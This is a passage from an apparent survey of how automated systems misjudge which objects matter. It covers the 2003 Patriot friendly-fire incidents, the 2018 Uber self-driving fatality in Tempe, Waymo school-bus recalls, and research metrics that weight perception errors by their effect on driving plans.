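After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

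About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but as the interceptor neared the place where one should have been, its own seeker found the F/A-18.

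Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says that when several Patriot radars were close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. On this account, the error came before classification, when the system detected something that wasn't there. The Defense Science Board's summary says instead that the software classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18.

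In a third incident in the same period, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

### Why the crews relied on the software

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that crews would catch these mistakes, but Hawley reports that nobody tested this assumption and that this finding never made it into the crews' training. According to *Machine Failing*, one known risk was that the software would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

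Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", which had grown after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's recommendations *automation bias*. The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the crews' training for its "rote drills". A crew that practises mainly on real threats will see that the missile symbol is nearly always right, and cannot learn how often it would be wrong when many friendly aircraft are flying.

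The job is also badly suited to people. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that is usually right and stepping in when it is wrong. He therefore puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, testers and commanders made years earlier.

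*Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. This seems right for a crew with 10 seconds and no link to other units, but less convincing for a crew with a minute, since the RAF board thought either a short delay or a better view of the airspace would probably have helped.

### Which explanation matters most

Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The RAF board found that if the Tornado's IFF had worked, its Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. But some equipment was bound to fail in 41,000 sorties, and a safe system has to allow for that. Correcting the classification criteria is more useful than correcting the IFF fault, because the criteria determined how the software would treat an aircraft that did not reply.

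Better links to other radars and to air traffic information would have helped in more situations. A battery could have checked a suspicious track against those sources, whether the cause was a broken IFF system, an overly broad target class or a false detection. The Defense Science Board found that such links were largely missing across the coalition's air defences and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

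*Machine Failing* examines how the Army and its contractor Raytheon had developed the software. They fixed the requirements early and let operators evaluate the system only near the end, when major changes were expensive. The study argues that earlier feedback could have shown the need for criteria that crews could adapt to the local threat. This would add to the RAF board's finding by explaining why a battery in Kuwait was still using worldwide criteria.

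### What changed afterwards

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned airspace and those who used it. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked by an exchange of signals after take-off, and that any failure should trigger a cockpit warning. Britain couldn't change Patriot, so the board asked for its full report to go to the American investigators and for British liaison officers to follow up on what the US did.

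In response to the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. The restriction removed nearly all the risk to friendly aircraft but made the risk of missing a missile much higher. It did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

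The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the links between air defence systems, giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. It replaced the launcher standby arrangement that had failed in the F/A-18 incident. The setting lets a crew reject a wrong classification, but they still need a reason to doubt it.

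Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question the system's classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training had not become much longer. During a test of upgraded software, he had found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. A decade later, similar incidents occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced unscripted events they hadn't practised.

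Neither the RAF summary nor the Defense Science Board's says whether the Army ever narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

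## The Uber test car that detected a pedestrian and did not brake in time

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a 49-year-old woman crossed the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The software had given her too little importance, the opposite of the Patriot software's error in 2003, when it classed a friendly aircraft as a missile.

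The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. A *safety driver* sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

### From first detection to impact

The car had eight radars, several cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to track each object, assign it a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predict where it would go. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the woman's class and predicted path changed:

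| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between still and along the left lane |
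| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the pedestrian crossed the car's path. The software then planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan could work only if she stood still, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only for a planned right turn.

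An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began a plan to slow the car gradually. The safety driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The car therefore had the data it needed. It reported no sensor faults, and it tracked the woman until it hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. That was a perception error, but a large object moving into the car's lane is dangerous whatever its class. The error was so serious because the software's rules made an object's importance depend on its class.

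### How the class determined the predicted path

The software treated an object as a threat only if the object's predicted path crossed the car's. The prediction therefore worked much like a filter, since the car did not respond to other objects.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software based its predictions on an object's *goal* and its *tracking history* (its earlier positions). The software assigned the goal based on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of moving with traffic along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, though only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

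Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The woman's class changed repeatedly, and after most of the changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. Mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle may look like a minor error, but here it changed what the car expected her to do. (A later section describes metrics that weight errors by their effect on driving.)

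The lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong predictions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle, so it had up to a second of her movement to work with. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal associated with that class apparently outweighed the evidence that she was moving sideways, although the NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its table shows.

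It is also unclear why the software never classed her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design didn't account for. But the same report describes how the software handled people away from crosswalks once it had classed them as pedestrians, so her location can't be the whole explanation.

Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without using crosswalks. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and they had trained with motorised dummies that simulated them. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber taught its drivers to watch for crossings like these but did not include them among the goals its software could assign. In the first section's terms, the fault was in the design specification as well as in the measurements.

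### What a reset does to a prediction

Some invented numbers show the effect of losing the history. Suppose a person in the middle of the left lane is walking towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second. If the software has tracked her for a moment, it can work out her speed and predict her position t seconds ahead:

predicted position = current position + speed × t.

At 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian will move 4.2 metres in three seconds. The lanes near the crash site were about 4.1 metres wide, so the software would predict that she will be in the middle of the car's lane and could start braking gently. If it has just reset the track, it has only one position and no speed, so it predicts that she will still be in the left lane in three seconds, out of the car's path.

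Now suppose that the software reclassifies her every half second. She walks 0.7 metres between resets, and each time the software detects her closer to the car's lane but again predicts that she will stay where she is. More observations don't improve the prediction, because the software discards them at each reset. It doesn't detect a conflict until she is already entering the lane, which is roughly what happened in Tempe.

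An object's past positions don't depend on how the software classifies it, so a change of class alone is a weak reason to discard them. Discarding them can make sense if the class changed because the software confused two objects, since the old positions may belong to the wrong one.

### Why the car waited before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding one of two limits. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The second was a *jerk* of 5 metres per second cubed, so the deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second.

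In an emergency the software started *action suppression*, which held back any planned braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the driver took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This concern was reasonable, because another vehicle had run into the back of a test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and unnecessary hard braking would make such collisions more likely.

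If the hazard remained after the second was up, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Slowing only gradually is hard to defend, because braking harder makes an impact less harmful and gives a person more time to get clear.

In terms of the threshold from the first section, Uber gave false alarms a heavy weight because it relied on the driver to intervene when the software missed a hazard. But the software did not alert her when the suppression began, and by the time the alarm sounded, she could do almost nothing.

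The car would probably have hit the woman even without the one-second delay. At the jerk limit, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking from a steady speed, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had started braking at once within its limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The same limits would have let the car stop in time if the software had predicted the crossing a little over two seconds before impact, when it had already been tracking her for more than three seconds.

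### The driver, the company and the factory brakes

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

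Uber's poor oversight contributed to the crash. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's videos before the crash. Uber had reason to review them, because it had identified 18 drivers who broke its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had recorded unusual events and could have served as a second observer.

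The NTSB describes the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Patriot's crews had the same difficult job of watching a machine that was usually right. The driver was responsible for her own behaviour, but Uber had made her the main protection against the software's known weaknesses and did little to check that she was watching.

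The NTSB listed two further contributing factors. The woman had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's transport department had supervised automated car testing too loosely.

Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

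Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 of the simulations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo has an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

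Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference therefore came from how hard each system was allowed to brake rather than how early it reacted.

### What Uber changed and how it tested the changes

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had changed the rules that failed in Tempe:

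- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if this can only soften the impact.
- Deceleration can build up four times as fast, because Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

Uber also worked with Volvo so that the factory warning and braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

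Uber tested the new software in a simulation using the sensor data from the crash. A version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the simulated collision.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes. The NTSB notes that the new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which ones changed the outcome. And because the software now classified her as a pedestrian, the simulation didn't test what would happen if her classification kept changing. Engineers could check that by feeding the original sequence of wrong classes into the new prediction software and seeing whether it still predicted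 that she would cross.

Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the suppression, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, the speed limit at the crash site, a car needs more than three times the braking distance. The software therefore has to assess objects much farther away, which could make false alarms more common.

### Robotaxis that stop for a school bus and then pass it

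More recent official documents describe driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that reacted to a hazard and then drove on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began looking into the problem in October 2025. NHTSA (2025) cites a media report of a Waymo car in Atlanta that failed to remain stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

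In an email to Waymo, Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 similar incidents in Austin, Texas. The letter asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused because it believed its latest software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

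Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that in certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars had evidently detected the bus, just as the Uber car in Tempe had detected the pedestrian. But this description doesn't establish that the software gave the bus too little weight, because the software could instead have misjudged whether the signals were still active.

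The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, that had a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

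In this case, the software identified what it needed to find out, but it acted on a single answer that was wrong. Waiting would have briefly delayed an empty car, while passing the bus could have endangered a child, so there was a strong case for waiting until the stop arms had retracted. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published this account.

The incident also happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query is still open and does not establish that the update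 failed.

Another Waymo recall concerns flooded roads. NHTSA (2026) states that the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something, but NHTSA doesn't say whether the software recognised it as water or estimated its depth. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

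Waymo's recall over closed freeway construction zones seems less like the Tempe crash, because at least part of the problem appears to be detection. The cars could enter the zones and continue at speed, and NHTSA says the planned update will make the software detect when a car is in one.

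## Measuring which road users matter to a driving system

The Uber car in Tempe tracked the pedestrian until it hit her, so it would have done well on a test that counted only detections. Researchers have looked for tests that also measure whether a driving system gives enough weight to the right road users, which requires a definition of importance. Some count an object as important if human drivers look at it, some if people mark it as affecting the driver's decision, and others if removing it or changing its motion would change the car's plan.

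### What detection scores leave out

Developers usually score a detector by its *average precision* (AP), which averages its precision over different levels of recall and runs from 0 to 1. *Mean average precision* (mAP) averages AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians. Within a class, every object counts equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

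nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, has its own detection score, NDS. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates properties such as an object's position and size. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, removed five vehicles from the list of detected objects in each scene and varied which ones they removed. NDS stayed roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

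A rising detection score may not mean better driving. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, followed a detector through 15 rounds of training. Its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) tended to keep rising, but two measures based on the car's plans improved little after the seventh round. One possible reason is that the many distant, difficult objects dominated training, while the detector struggled to improve on nearby ones.

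### Where drivers look

Many researchers have trained software to predict where drivers look, because good drivers quickly pick out what is relevant. Eye-tracking glasses can record a driver's gaze without anyone having to judge importance. But drivers also look at irrelevant things such as billboards, as Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019) note in *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, and they can attend to things they aren't looking at. If a group of people is crossing the road, a good driver keeps track of all of them through memory and peripheral vision, according to Zhang, Tawari and colleagues (2020) in *Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*.

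Gaze therefore produces both false alarms (the billboard) and misses (the pedestrian at the edge of the driver's vision). Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) add in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* that distracted or inexperienced drivers may not look at an important object. Software that predicted their gaze perfectly would miss the object too.

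### What annotators mark

Gao and colleagues collected 743 short videos of a car passing through intersections in two California cities. An annotator who knew which way the car would go imagined driving it and, for every second of video, drew boxes around the vehicles and people relevant to controlling it. After removing frames in which a traffic signal made everything unimportant, the researchers had 8,166 frames with 4,268 important objects, and more than half of the frames had none.

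They then trained a neural network to predict these labels from each object's appearance, movement and position. A second version also received the car's route, described by how sharply it curved over roughly the next 10 metres. The table gives AP as a percentage.

| Method | Left turns | Straight on | Right turns | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Without the route | 42.7 | 71.4 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
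| With the route | 51.7 | 73.2 | 58.3 | 70.8 |

Including the route added 9 points or more on turns but less than 2 overall, because the car was going straight in most frames. Scores rose much more for people (from 53.9 to 59.6) than for vehicles (from 76.8 to 77.2), presumably because somebody crossing a side street matters only if the car is about to turn into it. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no route from a planner and reconstructed it from how the car moved next, which a real system can't know.

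Zhang and colleagues used the same videos and labels to study how road users affect one another's importance. If a car ahead stands between the driver and some pedestrians, for example, the driver only has to avoid hitting that car. Their network reached an average precision (AP) of 71.4% without being given the route, and 68.3% when they removed the part that models these interactions. The network still failed in cases where the driver's car had stopped at an intersection before turning right, because nothing in the video showed that the pedestrians crossing on the right were about to matter.

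The example of the car ahead also shows that labels based on this definition leave out hazards that haven't yet affected the driver's decision. The pedestrians behind that car are unimportant to the current decision, but a careful driver would still want to know about them in case the car pulls away.

### How far annotators agree

Some of the labels in these videos look wrong or at least debatable. Zhang and colleagues found that the annotator had marked as important some parked cars that nobody was about to drive and, in one frame, a piece of road. Gao and colleagues noticed that the annotator tended to mark parked cars where the road was narrow, which is reasonable, but another driver might not do the same.

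Rahimpour, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Context Aware Road-user Importance Estimation (iCARE)*, tested how much differences between annotators affect measured performance. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect. Their software scored 0.69 against labels from the same source as its training labels, but 0.59 against a different annotator's labels. A simpler version that used only each road user's appearance fell from 0.65 to 0.53.

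Changing the annotator therefore lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.12, while improving the software had raised it by 0.04. A small lead over another method could easily reflect one annotator's habits. The researchers compared their software with each annotator but did not compare the annotators with each other, so 0.59 could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

The wording of the question may also matter. The iCARE videos match those of Gao and colleagues in number, length and location, so the two studies probably used the same drives. iCARE has 6,924 important road users in 9,995 frames, or 0.69 per frame, compared with 0.52 for Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues removed some frames, but those contained no important objects, so removing them didn't lower the total. iCARE's definition includes road users that *will* affect the car's movement, which may have led annotators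 to mark more road users as important.

Route information made less difference in iCARE. Adding each road user's location and the car's actual future path raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.67. Replacing the path with features from a network trained to predict it raised the score to 0.69, perhaps because those features also describe the lanes and road layout.

For their Traffic Object Importance dataset, described in *On-Road Object Importance Estimation*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one experienced driver label the objects and a second check the labels. The two discussed any label the second driver disputed, and brought in a third person if they couldn't agree. This should remove careless errors, but it also hides honest disagreement, because the dataset records only the final label. The researchers don't report how often the second driver objected.

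Only 5,052 of the 44,120 objects in this dataset are important, so accuracy is a poor measure. When Nan and colleagues tested older methods on their data, two of them, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, marked every object as unimportant. Both still had an accuracy of 91%, compared with 92% for the new model, but their F1 scores were 0, compared with 0.54 for the new model.

The new model uses how fast the car is rotating to estimate whether the driver is turning, and then emphasises part of the image. With this step, AP rose from 49% to 60%. For a left turn, the model emphasises the right side because an earlier study found that drivers pay more attention to that side when turning left. A model can therefore still rely on assumptions about drivers' attention even when its labels don't come from gaze.

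### Removing and moving vehicles in a simulator

Gupta and colleagues asked people to mark a wider range of objects, including those that could affect the driver later. Their dataset, HOIST (Human-annotated Object Importance in Simulated Traffic), comes from the driving simulator CARLA. A rule-based program drove a car along six routes in six towns, and the researchers cut the recordings into 13-second videos seen from above. They kept 409 videos and limited the number that showed only straight driving, where the vehicles just ahead and behind are usually the important ones.

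The researchers hired 188 people with US driving licences to label 15 videos each, and used practice rounds to exclude anyone who hadn't understood the task. The annotators marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car when the video ended. At least five people labelled each video. An object counted as important if three or more annotators marked it and as unimportant if no more than one did. The researchers left out objects with exactly two votes. This gave 597 important vehicles and 45 important pedestrians.

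The researchers then estimated each vehicle's importance with *counterfactuals*, altered versions of the scene. They began by deleting the vehicle's laser points from the sensor data and running LAV, a driving system that plans the car's path as a series of 20 points. The removal score is

removal score = Σ ‖wₖ − w′ₖ‖²,

where wₖ is the k-th point of the original path and w′ₖ is the same point after the deletion. If the car could go faster without a slow vehicle ahead, and each point moved by 2 metres, the score would be 20 × 2² = 80. If the path stayed the same, it would be 0.

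Removal finds only the vehicles that already affect the plan. To find potential hazards, the researchers changed each vehicle's predicted path as if it had suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. They made the same changes to the car's own path, in case it had to make an emergency manoeuvre. They counted a collision if the two paths came too close at the same moment, and gave earlier collisions higher scores. They rescaled the removal and collision scores from 0 to 1 and used the larger. They scored pedestrians only by their distance from the car.

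| Method | AP |
|---|---|
| All objects equally important | 0.159 |
| Removal only | 0.466 |
| Attention weights from PlanT | 0.572 |
| Changes of speed or direction only | 0.621 |
| Distance from the car | 0.630 |
| Full method | 0.710 |

Removal alone matched the annotators' judgments less well than distance did. The annotators evidently cared, as instructed, about vehicles that weren't affecting the car but could. Lane changes contributed most to the full method, whose AP fell to 0.565 without them. The attention weights of PlanT, a planning network, indicate how much it relies on each vehicle. These weights also did worse than distance, probably because PlanT plans only a short time ahead.

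These results depend on some generous choices, such as excluding objects with two votes, which are among the hardest to judge. If all 188 people completed 15 videos besides the practice rounds, each video had about seven annotators on average, so three votes could be a minority. The view from above may also have shown annotators vehicles that a driver couldn't see.

The method also inherits LAV's mistakes. In one scene, deleting a truck made LAV plan to slow down for no good reason, so the truck received the wrong score. Gupta and colleagues suggest using such cases to find situations that the driving software handles badly.

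### Comparing the plans themselves

Philion and colleagues measure how much a detector's errors change the car's plan, instead of asking people to label importance. They use a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded paths from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the objects around a car during the previous two seconds. It estimates the probability that the car will be in each small square of ground at a series of moments over about the next four seconds.

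The researchers run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their metric, the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), adds up the differences over all the future moments:

PKL = Σ D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. If the detector makes no errors, P and Q are identical and PKL is 0.

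An invented scene has 20 objects, including a pedestrian about to cross and ten parked cars. For simplicity, the example covers one future moment and two possible positions for the vehicle, stopped before the crossing or beyond it. With all 20 objects as input, the planner gives these positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Detector's error | Recall | Stopped | Beyond | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
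| Misses the pedestrian | 95% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 |
| Misses ten parked cars | 50% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The PKL for the missed pedestrian is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.758. The detector that misses the parked cars has much lower recall, but missing the pedestrian gives a PKL almost 900 times as high.

Philion and colleagues checked their metric, PKL, against people's judgments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Participants saw two sets of faulty detections for the same scene and chose the more dangerous one. Their choices agreed with PKL's ranking rather than NDS's in 79% of 730 responses. The study used only pairs that the two metrics ranked differently, so the result shows which metric is better in those cases but not how often either is right. Some participants' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task and thought the car had hit something.

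### A change of plan is not the same as harm

Li and Yang object that the size of a change in plan isn't a reliable measure of its harm. A car might make a long but harmless detour around a traffic cone that doesn't exist, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. They therefore measure how an error changes the planner's preference between actions. Suppose driving on has a utility of −10 if there is a cone in the way and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. If the road is clear, the planner prefers to drive on by a margin of 5.

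Suppose a detector wrongly reports a 40% chance of a cone. Driving on has an expected utility of −4, so the planner still chooses it, but by a margin of only 1. A metric based only on the chosen action records no error, while Li and Yang's metric records a loss of 4. Li and Yang asked ten drivers to compare pairs of real scenarios where the metrics disagreed about which error was worse. The drivers sided with the new metric over PKL 61% of the time and over NDS 82% of the time.

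In one test of the new metric, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop. The metric rated failing to detect an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than failing to detect one at 20, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle anyway. But a rough calculation suggests that braking over those 20 metres would have cut the impact speed to between 6 and 9 metres per second. If the obstacle is a person, that could decide whether they survive. A metric based on a planner's utilities can reflect this difference only if the utilities do.

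### When the planner ignores something important

A more basic objection to every metric that relies on a planner is that a dangerous fault in the planner can make a faulty detector look safe. If the planner takes no notice of a child standing at the kerb, it makes the same plan whether or not the detector finds the child. P and Q are then identical, so the missed child has a PKL of 0.

The planner that Philion and colleagues used has such a gap, because its input shows where detected objects are but not what they are. The input consists of three map layers and one layer of object positions for each of five moments. If a detector mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle, as happened in Tempe, but placed the box correctly, PKL would not change.

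Li and Yang reply that developers should verify the planner through benchmarks, simulation or road tests before using it to judge a detector. They add that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Verifying the planner is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because road tests contain few dangerous situations and a planner could pass them and still ignore something rare.

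Developers could remove each object that people had marked as important and see whether the plan changed. If it didn't, either the people were too cautious or the planner had failed to respond to something it should have, and an engineer could look at the scene to find out which.

Another option is to do without a planner. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object. For an object ahead that moves at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

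a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is the reaction time. With a closing speed of 12 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a missed object at 30 metres requires 2.7 metres per second squared, and one at 15 metres requires 6.3. For an object that doesn't exist, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it.

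On nuScenes and a similar dataset, 65% to 93% of detection errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. A planner's faults can't affect their method, but it doesn't account for lanes or traffic rules. It also treats a person and a cardboard box alike if both require the same braking. They recommend it for finding errors worth examining, not as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

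### Two objects with the same effect

Removing objects one at a time can also fail when the planner works perfectly. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car has to brake for either of them. Removing just one leaves the plan unchanged, so each appears unimportant, although missing both would be disastrous. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every object that would by itself justify the current braking.

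Their system also looks for objects that the detector may have missed, which removal can't do. It first examines the whole image at low resolution and chooses an action, then places imaginary objects at points on the road and records where one would change that action. It examines at high resolution only those areas and the objects that led to its current action, and repeats the process until the action no longer changes.

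On three driving datasets, the system chose the same action as it did with a full high-resolution examination in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while its detectors processed 22% to 27% as many pixels. But the same planner chose both actions, so comparing them can't reveal anything that the planner wrongly ignores.

### Current practice

Recent papers acknowledge that some road users matter more than others, but the standard scores remain in use. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that only a few road users directly affect a car's plan and calls for metrics that reflect this. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that counts only unobstructed objects with a significant effect on planning. This version separates safe missed detections from unsafe ones but excludes a pedestrian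 hidden behind a van, whom a careful driver would try to anticipate.

*End-to-end* driving models learn to turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *DriveMamba* (2026) presents one such model and still uses mAP and NDS to measure detection. For planning, it reports the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, and how often the planned path would cause a collision. These figures don't show which road users influenced the plan. A model could ignore a pedestrian at the kerb and still match the human driver's path if the pedestrian never stepped into the road.

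The HOIST method could reveal this, because it only needs to change the sensor data and observe the planned path. Deleting a pedestrian from a laser scan is fairly simple. With camera images, engineers would also have to fill in the background convincingly, or the model might react to the edit instead of the missing person.

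## Robots that learn from people which observations matter

The driving researchers could collect people's judgments in advance because they already had recordings of the roads, but no recordings exist of an unexplored stretch of seabed, and scientists may not know what interests them there until they see it. A robot can send them only a few images during a dive because underwater links use sound, which carries very little data. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, propose a robot that sends a scientist one image at a time, asks whether it is interesting, and uses the answers to decide where to go.

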